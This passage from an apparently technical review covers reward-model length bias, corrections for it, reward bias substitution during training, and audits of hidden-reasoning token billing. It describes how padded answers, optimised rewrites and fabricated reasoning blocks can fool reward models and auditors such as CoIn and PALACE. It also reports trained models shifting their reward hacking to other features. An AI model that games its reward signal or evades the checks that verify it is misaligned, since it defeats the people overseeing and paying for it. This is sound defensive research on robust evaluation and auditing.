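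On the same general test, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. That model gives padded answers lower scores in mathematics but gives longer answers higher scores across general questions. The direction of a length bias can therefore depend on the kind of text as well as on the model.

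Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, provide separate evidence that such directions influence scores. They studied seven biases in AI judges, including one towards wordy answers, and found a direction for each in three open models. Adding the direction to a judge's hidden state reproduced biased scores on unaltered answers, and subtracting it restored normal scores on altered ones. Random directions of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect.

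This approach did not work for some biases. Fein and colleagues could not stop reward models from agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion without also making them agree less with correct ones. In that case, useful information and bias apparently share the same direction. Correcting for length could cause the same problem where fuller answers are better.

### A second correction made at inference time

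*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that adjusts individual neurons in a reward model. CIRM finds the neurons whose outputs rise or fall most consistently with a surface feature (length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the question) and holds them at their median value whenever the model scores an answer. It changes fewer than 2% of the neurons.

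The table compares CIRM with two length-only corrections on the reward model FsfairX. The fixed penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character. Huang and colleagues' calibration estimates the usual score for each length and subtracts it. The first two columns of figures come from one benchmark and the last two from another, in which style covers both length and formatting.

| Correction | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | When it is shorter | When it has the more elaborate style | When it has the plainer style |
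|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

CIRM avoided the losses that the other methods caused when the better answer was longer or more elaborate, but it hardly reduced the bias. On pairs where the shorter answer was better, it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the fixed penalty. Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of a trade-off as CIRM's main strength. Such a small correction would be of little use to a defender facing padded answers.

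On the second benchmark, the calibration overcorrected, turning a strong preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones about half as large. An author who knew about the correction could exploit it by writing plainer answers.

Removing a direction seems to deal with length more effectively than CIRM does, since it almost eliminated DeBERTa's correlation with length. But the comparison is indirect because the two studies used different reward models and tests. CIRM also covers several features at once, whereas the direction that Fein and colleagues removed covers only length.

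A defender may not know which feature needs correcting. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares a correction for each of several features and chooses among them for each new dataset. It does this by measuring how strongly the scores vary with each feature in the new answers, without needing to know which answers are better. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on pairs where style favours the worse answer. In an audit, however, the party being checked writes the answers being measured, so it could try to steer the choice of correction.

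### Prepared pairs and optimised answers

In the padding tests, researchers write the pairs in advance without consulting the scorer. As with the fixed strings tried on Laya, the average result understates what an attacker can gain by choosing the highest-scoring of many versions. Training a language model on reward scores has much the same effect as choosing versions this way.

Lamparth and colleagues tested two corrections under mild optimisation: the removal of a length direction and the calibration by Huang and colleagues. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. The prompts were school mathematics problems and general requests from a set called AlpacaEval.

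After calibration, the average size of the correlation between score and length rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt. This comparison matters because the reward model is used only to choose among answers to the same prompt. The calibration looked excellent only when the researchers pooled answers to all the general prompts, which gave a fall from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the within-prompt correlation for each reward model, where a positive number means that longer answers tend to score higher.

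| Reward model | General, uncorrected | General, direction removed | General, calibrated | Mathematics, uncorrected | Mathematics, direction removed | Mathematics, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | +0.297 | −0.005 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.001 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | +0.022 | −0.007 | +0.112 |
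| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | −0.005 | −0.008 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | −0.024 | −0.013 | +0.074 |

After calibration, the four newer models favoured shorter answers to general prompts and longer answers to mathematics problems. An attacker could exploit both biases by matching the length of an answer to the type of question.

Picking the highest-scoring of many answers magnifies the effect of these small correlations on length. If scores and lengths follow bell curves, the best of 64 answers scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and its length differs from the average by about 2.3 standard deviations times the correlation. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on general prompts, the uncorrected model would pick answers about 0.2 standard deviations longer than average, while the calibrated one would pick answers about 0.5 standard deviations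 shorter.

Removing the direction brought the correlation closer to zero for all five models on general prompts, and a judge that adjusts for length rated the selected answers higher for four of them. In mathematics, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models moved by at most 0.2 points. With the calibration, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

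Fein and Lamparth worked on both studies, so this retest compares their own method with a competitor's. They also ran the calibration at one fixed strength without tuning it for each reward model, as its developers had done. Tuning might have improved the results.

The direction also had to suit the text, so for the general prompts the researchers built a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. A defender would therefore need representative examples for each kind of question.

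### Whether optimisation moves to another bias

Even if a correction removes the reward for length, training still pushes the model toward higher scores, and the model may learn to produce another feature that the reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, comparing four answers to each prompt in the way that PALACE's training compares estimates. The researchers subtracted a fixed length penalty from the score:

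corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × (answer length in tokens / 100)

They did four training runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then tested each model on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words while stating how confident it was.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
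| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 points at the highest setting while stated confidence rose. Training without the penalty barely changed either, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success.

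It is less clear that optimisation moved from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, with 15 points coming from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence. The penalty might mainly have discouraged something that helped the model answer correctly, with a small rise in confidence as a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues call that kind of failure overcorrection when no other bias changes, but they classify this result as substitution because confidence did change.

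Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and Fein and colleagues found that average accuracy fell by 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of doubt. Expressing doubt also takes extra words, so a length penalty further discourages it. However, Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the trained model's scores had come to depend more on confidence.

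The experiments also trained only one model, using one reward model and one set of prompts. Across the four runs at the highest setting, the plausible range for trivia accuracy was 29% to 52%, so the size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. At the middle setting, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Another possible substitute, abandoning right answers under pressure from a user, showed no significant change in frequency.

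The study also includes a proof that tests on prepared texts cannot certify a correction. In the example behind the proof, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the prepared texts. In the answers that the model writes before training, length and quality have correlation ρ. After training, the correction has changed average quality by

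change in quality = −ρ / β

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If β = 1 and ρ = −0.5, the correction raises quality by 0.5. If ρ = +0.5, it lowers quality by 0.5. The prepared texts are the same in both cases, so no test on them can reveal which will happen.

This result is convincing, but it does not prove that optimisation moves to another bias, because Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an untargeted feature as substitution if quality does not improve. In their example of harmful substitution, confidence falls. The proof does show why a defender needs to test a correction on answers optimised against it. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution.

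### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training (training on attacked examples) worked well for Laya against planted sentences but much less well against character edits. Tamber and colleagues studied this kind of transfer in reward models and two kinds of model that rank search results.

One attack on a reward model edited a rejected answer until it outscored the better one, in up to 512 steps. Another inserted unrelated sentences into good answers and succeeded if the score rose. The table shows success rates against a reward model with ordinary training, one also trained to give paraphrases similar scores, and one trained with four other methods together.

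| Attack | Ordinary training | Paraphrase training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 92.7% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the model's internals | 95.3% | 94.0% | 64.7% |
| Word swaps chosen to fit the context | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.33% | 2.23% | 0.03% |

Combined training made simple edits and guided swaps much less successful, and accuracy on ordinary answers fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. Successful attacks also needed more steps. The success rate of word swaps that fit the context barely changed, but their average number of steps rose from 49 to 83. These swaps are the closest of the four attacks to natural rewording, but they may change an answer's meaning, and they do not pad it.

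Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against another. For the search models, training on inserted text did little against word and character edits, and training on edits did not reliably help against inserted text. Reward models did better, since training them on inserted sentences also gave some protection against edits.

Paraphrase training helped very little, so training an auditor on several wordings of each answer may not protect it much. Tamber and colleagues did not test padding that preserves meaning, so training on short and long versions of the same answer might still work better against that attack.

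The low success rate for inserted sentences is an average over many random sentences, whereas the other attacks searched for an edit that worked. If an attacker made 100 independent tries, at least one would succeed about 91% of the time against ordinary training and 3% against combined training.

Tamber and colleagues also used the hardened reward models to train language models. An AI judge slightly preferred these models' answers to those of models trained with ordinary reward models. In one comparison, the hardened version won 46.3% of the time and lost 42.6%. The language models also drifted less from their starting point, which is consistent with less exploitation of the reward model. Because AI judges have their own biases, the small margin is weaker evidence than the direct attack results.

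### Length penalties in a billing audit

A fixed length penalty would give a provider a similar choice between padding and shortening its answers in a billing audit. Suppose the auditor's estimate rises by s hidden tokens for each extra visible token, and the defender subtracts k tokens from the estimate for each visible token. Each extra visible token then changes the estimate by s − k, so padding raises the estimate when s is larger than k, and shortening raises it when s is smaller.

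A single penalty works only if s is the same for every kind of question, and the reward model results cast doubt on this. Suppose s is 3 for general questions and 0.5 for mathematics, and the defender sets k at 2. Adding 100 tokens to a general answer then raises the estimate by 100, and removing 100 tokens from a mathematics answer raises it by 150.

Billing limits the second option, because a shorter answer also earns less. If visible and hidden tokens are priced the same, the provider in the mathematics example bills for 100 fewer visible tokens but can report 150 more hidden ones, a net gain of 50. In general, shortening is profitable only when k exceeds s by more than 1. With the general answer, the provider can charge for 100 extra visible tokens and 100 extra hidden ones. A slightly excessive penalty is therefore safer for the customer than a slightly insufficient one, although it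 would underestimate honest long answers' hidden tokens.

A defender who removed an internal direction would not have to guess s. PALACE already has a separate adapter for each domain, so it could also have a separate direction for each. But the method would need adapting, because PALACE generates some reasoning and then writes its estimate as text, rather than producing a score in a single step. Like shortening, removing a direction would probably reduce accuracy on honest answers.

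A provider could then try other changes, such as adding headings or splitting a calculation into more steps. A test with an optimising rewriter should therefore record changes in formatting and content as well as length.

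## Billing audits that rely less on what the provider writes

Even if the auditor corrects for length, the provider can still rewrite an answer until it gets the estimate it wants. An audit can instead limit what the provider can choose. The auditor can keep its test secret until the provider has handed over its evidence, send requests that would expose manipulation, or have the tokens counted as the model generates them.

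### Committing to the reasoning before choosing the test

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that examines samples of the hidden reasoning. The provider splits the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then uses an embedding model picked by the auditor to turn each token and each block into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The provider joins each token's list to its block's list to make a fingerprint for that token.

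The provider next runs each fingerprint through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short code. In practice, nobody can find two different inputs with the same code. The provider then builds a hash tree by hashing the codes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single code, the root, is left. Once the provider has sent the root to the auditor, it can't change any fingerprint without changing the root.

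To check a token, the auditor asks for its fingerprint and the neighbouring codes on the path up to the root, then recalculates the root. With 4,096 tokens, the auditor needs only 12 neighbouring codes, because each level of the tree has half as many codes as the one below.

A provider that merely claimed extra tokens would have nothing to show if the auditor asked for one of them. But it could fill the tree with irrelevant text, so CoIn also uses two trained scorers. One estimates whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other whether the block is relevant to the answer. The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and accepts the bill if the scores are high enough. Otherwise it adds another block and tries again. If it runs out of blocks, it flags the provider, and the user can ask to see the original reasoning.

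CoIn detected 94.7% of padded reasoning on average when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one. When fake tokens amounted to 10% of the reasoning, it detected 40.1%. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider has less to gain from such small additions.

The scorers also made mistakes on honest reasoning. The relevance scorer rejected 12.1% of genuine blocks, and the scorer for individual tokens rejected 17.1% of genuine samples. A genuine block may have little to do with the final answer because it belongs to an approach the model abandoned. When the researchers showed a language model the genuine blocks that the relevance scorer had rejected, it rejected 36.7% of them too.

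Hoque and colleagues found that CoIn can accept plausible blocks that the model never generated while answering. This is partly because a provider with a copy of the scorers can test blocks before committing to them. The researchers therefore tested a defence in which the auditor chooses the scorer only after receiving the root.

One experiment used six versions of CoIn's scorers, trained with three embedding models and two ways of making fake training examples. Of 100 blocks fabricated to satisfy one version, that version accepted 73, while the other five accepted 28, 5, 5, 2 and 0. If the auditor picked one of the six at random, a fabricated block would pass about 19% of the time.

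Hoque and colleagues tried fabricating blocks to satisfy four or six versions at once, but none of the blocks passed any version. Preparing each training example took 27 minutes with four versions and 62 with six. The researchers accept that a provider with more resources might still succeed.

The defence also complicates the commitment, because the provider needs to know the embedding model before it can make the fingerprints. An auditor choosing among three embedding models later would probably have to require fingerprints from all three. Choosing between scorers for the same embedding model avoids this, and in the one case tested it cut acceptance from 73% to 5%.

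Keeping the scorer secret would stop a provider from comparing the estimates for several versions of an answer before sending one. It would help less against the long rewrites that raised PALACE's estimates, because the rewriter in that experiment wrote longer answers without seeing those estimates. If most auditors learn that longer answers follow longer reasoning, a provider can exploit the pattern without knowing which auditor it will face.

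Hoque and colleagues also proposed a check for reasoning that contains near-copies of its own blocks, since such copies tend to receive almost identical scores. They calculated that it would catch 95.0% of copies with one added token and 56% of copies with ten. It would also flag 7.4% of honest reasoning. If one response in 100 contained copies with one added token, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

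Under CoIn, these false alarms expose the reasoning the provider wanted to hide, because the provider answers a flag by disclosing it. Hoque and colleagues recommend that a flag lead to a review rather than automatic rejection. Even in a successful CoIn audit, the auditor sees the embeddings of about 38% of the blocks on average. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text from what an audit exposes, they recovered much of the general meaning but little of the wording.

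### Asking the service for a longer answer

CoIn can't work without the provider's help, but Chen and colleagues' test for secretly lengthened answers needs only ordinary access to the service. The test sends each question with and without a request for more detail.

The test relies on a pattern the researchers call saturation. Applying one of their five lengthening methods made answers much longer, but strengthening the method added far less. In 19 of 20 comparisons, a method also added less on average to answers that another method had already lengthened than to normal ones. A customer's request for more detail should therefore have less effect on a service that is already lengthening its answers.

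Chen and colleagues explain saturation through the special token that ends a model's answer. The model assigns this token a probability at each step. The first lengthening method sharply reduced the token's average probability, and further methods reduced it only slightly.

The explanation is plausible, but the measurement exaggerates the evidence for it. The measurement averages the stopping probability over every step, including the last one, where it is usually high. Suppose the probability is 90% at the last step and close to zero before that. The average is then about 0.9% for a 100-token answer and 0.09% for a 1,000-token answer, so longer answers automatically get lower averages. The audit uses only the lengths of the answers, so it does not depend on this measurement.

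Let L₀ be the length of the normal answer and L₁ the length of the answer to the request for more detail. The audit calculates

gain = max(0, L₁ − L₀) / (L₀ + 1)

A question scores 0 if the answer grew by more than 60%, 1 if it grew by less, and 2 if it did not grow. The standard audit uses 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least 3. To avoid a flag, a service must therefore lengthen its answers by more than 60% on at least 18 of the 20 questions.

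Chen and colleagues report an average detection rate of 85.1%, calculated as the area under a curve. They varied the share of requests that the provider manipulated from 0% to 100% and measured how often the audit raised an alarm at each level. They then averaged the alarm rates over the whole range, and across five lengthening methods and four open models. A perfect audit would score 97.5% on this measure, since it should raise no alarm when the provider manipulates nothing. The chance of catching a particular provider depends on how often it manipulates its answers, so it may be higher or lower than 85.1%.

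A test that compares answers with those of a trusted local copy of the model scored 71.7%, and one that compares them with past answers scored 66.7%. Using 50 questions instead of 20 raised the new audit's score to 94.4%.

The false positive rate averaged below 2% in each of three honest setups. The highest rate for a single model was 7.30%, for Qwen3-32B with an instruction that told it only to be a helpful assistant. An auditor testing an unfamiliar model therefore could not assume that the average rate would hold.

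This matters for the test of 15 commercial third-party services that offer access to OpenAI's models. The table groups the results by the model each service advertised.

| Advertised model | Services tested | Services flagged | Audit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 3 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 2 | 1 | 0, 3 |
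| codex-auto-review | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At a false-positive rate of 2%, an auditor would flag fewer than one of 15 honest services on average, so seven flags are unlikely to be chance if that rate applies. But six of the seven only just reached the threshold, and every flagged service advertised a newer model than gpt-4o-mini. Newer models may normally explain their answers more fully, or their reported token counts may include hidden reasoning that varies between requests. Services advertising the same model also got different scores, which is better evidence that the services themselves differed, though with 20 questions each, some of that difference could be chance.

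A flag shows only that asking for more detail had less effect than expected. It does not show whether the provider added a hidden instruction, changed the model or had an honest reason for wanting fuller answers. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that increases billable output as manipulation, even if the provider made it to improve quality. A service that is not flagged may still be manipulating requests, but too few for 20 questions to detect.

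An audited provider could recognise the request for more detail and stop manipulating that answer. This would backfire, because the second answer would be shorter and the gain smaller. To avoid detection, the provider would instead have to recognise that the normal question is part of an audit, which is difficult if it looks like ordinary traffic. Customers should probably use their own questions, since a provider could keep a list of public test questions.

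The attack on PALACE uses a separate model to rewrite finished answers, which none of the five methods in the study does. The answering model stops normally and the rewriter adds length afterwards, so a request for more detail should still have its full effect on the original answer. Whether the audit would detect the rewriting depends on how the rewriter treats short and long answers.

A rewriter that makes every answer 50% longer, as in the earlier example, leaves the gain almost unchanged. One that adds 200 tokens to every answer would be easier to notice. Normal answers of 100 and 250 tokens would become 300 and 450, and the gain would fall from about 1.5 to 0.5, which is low enough to count as evidence. A provider that knew about the test would therefore lengthen every answer by the same percentage.

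### Counting tokens as the model generates them

Seeing the reasoning would not fully solve the problem, because a tokeniser can often split the same text in more than one way. One statistical audit therefore compares each reported token count with an estimate and accumulates the evidence over many requests. Hoque and colleagues showed that a provider could overstate its total by 50.85% over 1,000 requests without triggering this audit, because small understatements on most requests hid large overstatements on the others.

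They suggest counting the tokens in trusted hardware instead. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner change it. A metering program in an enclave could count the tokens it receives and sign the result with a key that the provider doesn't have. For reasoning that the customer can see, the signed count would establish how many tokens the text contained.

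For hidden reasoning, the signature proves much less. The enclave counts the text the provider submits but cannot verify that the model generated it while answering the customer. In the earlier example, the model generated 950 hidden tokens and the provider wanted to bill for 1,646. If the provider padded the reasoning to that length before submitting it, the enclave would sign an accurate count of the padded text. A hash tree has the same weakness. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) notes that such commitments tie a provider to a sequence of tokens without proving that the model ran faithfully.

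Attested inference closes this gap by running the model in the protected hardware too. The hardware signs a code that identifies the loaded program. That program both generates and counts the tokens, so the provider cannot add text between the two steps. In the design by Du and colleagues, the provider registers the model, the tokeniser and the rules for counting and pricing in advance, so an auditor can check each receipt against them.

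The customer still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Someone independent must also have examined the program, because the signed code identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. Otherwise, a provider could attest to a program that counts every token twice.

Protected hardware is no longer very slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it reduced throughput (the amount of text a machine generates in a given time) by about 1% to 3% with carefully tuned software and by 30% to 40% with standard settings. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, so other measurements are a useful check. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, gives 4% to 8% for NVIDIA's older H100 processors and notes that very large models have had little testing. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under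 Intel TDX* (2026) recommends planning for 15% to 25% extra capacity, based on two models and one processor.

*OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are already using this hardware to build protected systems for running language models commercially. The main purpose of these systems is secrecy, and Anthropic likewise describes its own design as a way to protect user data and model weights. For billing, a provider would also have to include a token counter in the attested program and send customers the signed counts.

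Du and colleagues measured the overhead of the receipts. With receipts signed by the provider, their system ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of normal throughput and spent 54 to 66 milliseconds per request on work other than running the model. These figures probably leave out most of the work needed to show that a count is true, since a provider can sign a false count as quickly as a correct one.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, and for each response it calculates a proof that this model produced those tokens. Anyone with the proof can check it without the weights. The table gives results for three systems from November 2026.

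| System | Model | Reported cost of a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time | Yes |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, the random choices behind it and where it stopped, which is close to what a billing audit needs. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, but the method suits only models with public weights, because repeated proofs would eventually leak private weights. The provider must also serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. This version's most likely next token matched the ordinary model's 86.3% of the time, although the two scored similarly on standard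 tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Anthropic developed FlashProve and introduced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The overhead figure in the table comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). According to Solberg, who is developing a rival system, FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time and by default proves only one of them. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, though by a looser standard. In the earlier example, o4-mini used 2,624 reasoning tokens on one problem about a ship, so a billing audit would need a limit higher than 1,024.

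*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) addresses the billing problem most directly, because its proofs are meant to hide the reasoning and the provider's instructions as well as the weights. But the model in the table is tiny by commercial standards, and Song says part of the mathematical argument for secrecy is unfinished.

A faster approach is for the provider to commit to a record of the whole computation and reveal only small parts of it on request. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof from an older system. Checking a few parts gives a weaker guarantee than proving everything. Full proofs are also getting faster, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, describes real-time proofs for the leading models as increasingly plausible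 in the coming years.

A third party could also repeat the computation. Solberg notes that this requires an honest party with the weights and a computation that gives the same result every time. Ordinary inference doesn't meet the second requirement, because small rounding differences depend on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing, and one changed token can alter everything after it. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* showed how much token counts can vary between runs of the same problem, so a fresh run would be a poor check on a single bill. Instead, the third party would have to check the provider's recorded tokens against the model, allowing for small numerical differences. *VeriLLM* (2025) concludes that both repeated computation and cryptographic proofs face significant practical limits.

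None of these methods prevents a provider from making the model generate more than it needs. Sun and colleagues describe a provider that adds a hidden instruction to think in as many steps as possible. The model does generate the extra tokens, so an accurate meter includes them in the bill. The test by Chen and colleagues checks for this kind of manipulation in visible answers, but customers have no equivalent for hidden reasoning. An attested program could help if it also prevented the provider from changing its instructions to the model and an independent auditor had read them.

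### Whether an imperfect audit is enough

Sun and colleagues present CoIn as a deterrent. A provider that repeatedly failed audits would lose customers' trust, so audits could discourage overcharging without catching every case. Hoque and colleagues go further and call for token counts tied to evidence that the provider does not control.

How well deterrence works depends on how differently an audit treats honest and dishonest providers. Suppose a provider gains g by overcharging for one request, the auditor checks a share a of all requests, and each flag costs the provider F in fines or lost business. Let d be the chance that a check flags an overcharged request, and h the chance that it flags an honest one. Overcharging adds a(d − h)F to the provider's expected penalties, so it is unprofitable if

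a(d − h)F > g

For the near-copy check, d = 0.95 and h = 0.074. If the provider gains 2 cents per request and the auditor checks one request in 100, the penalty for each flag must exceed $2.28. An honest provider would then lose about 0.17 cents per request to false alarms. If the dishonest provider made larger changes to its copies, d would fall to 0.56, the penalty would have to exceed $4.12, and the honest provider would lose more. This is one reason Sun and colleagues list a low false-positive rate among their principles for auditing.

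PALACE fares much worse on this measure. With a tolerance of 33%, it would flag about 12% of honest answers to general questions, but never a count that matched its own estimate for a long rewrite. Since d is then smaller than h, a larger penalty would hurt the honest provider more than the dishonest one.

*Computational Challenges in Token Economics* mentions reducing the incentive to misreport as another option. For example, a provider that charged a fixed price per request would gain nothing by overstating its tokens. However, it would profit from using fewer tokens or a cheaper model than the customer expected, so the customer would need a way to audit quality.

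Proofs can also deter false counts when only some requests are checked, which lowers their cost. Du and colleagues let the provider commit to the details of each run in its receipt and calculate a proof only if the auditor later selects that request. At Sable's 6.4 cents per proof, checking one request in 100 would cost an average of 0.064 cents per request. A check would almost always flag a false count and almost never flag an honest one, so at that rate a penalty of just over $2 would outweigh a gain of 2 cents from a false count.

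In the system by Du and colleagues, an audit is incomplete if the provider does not supply the required records by the deadline. Unless the contract treats an incomplete audit as a failed one, a provider that overcharged could avoid failing by withholding the records.

Sampled proofs for commercial models would also need a system that hides the weights and the reasoning, handles long responses and costs about as little as Sable. The provider would have to agree to issue the receipts. Customers can already run the test by Chen and colleagues without anyone's permission, for the price of 40 requests. However, it covers only the visible part of the bill.
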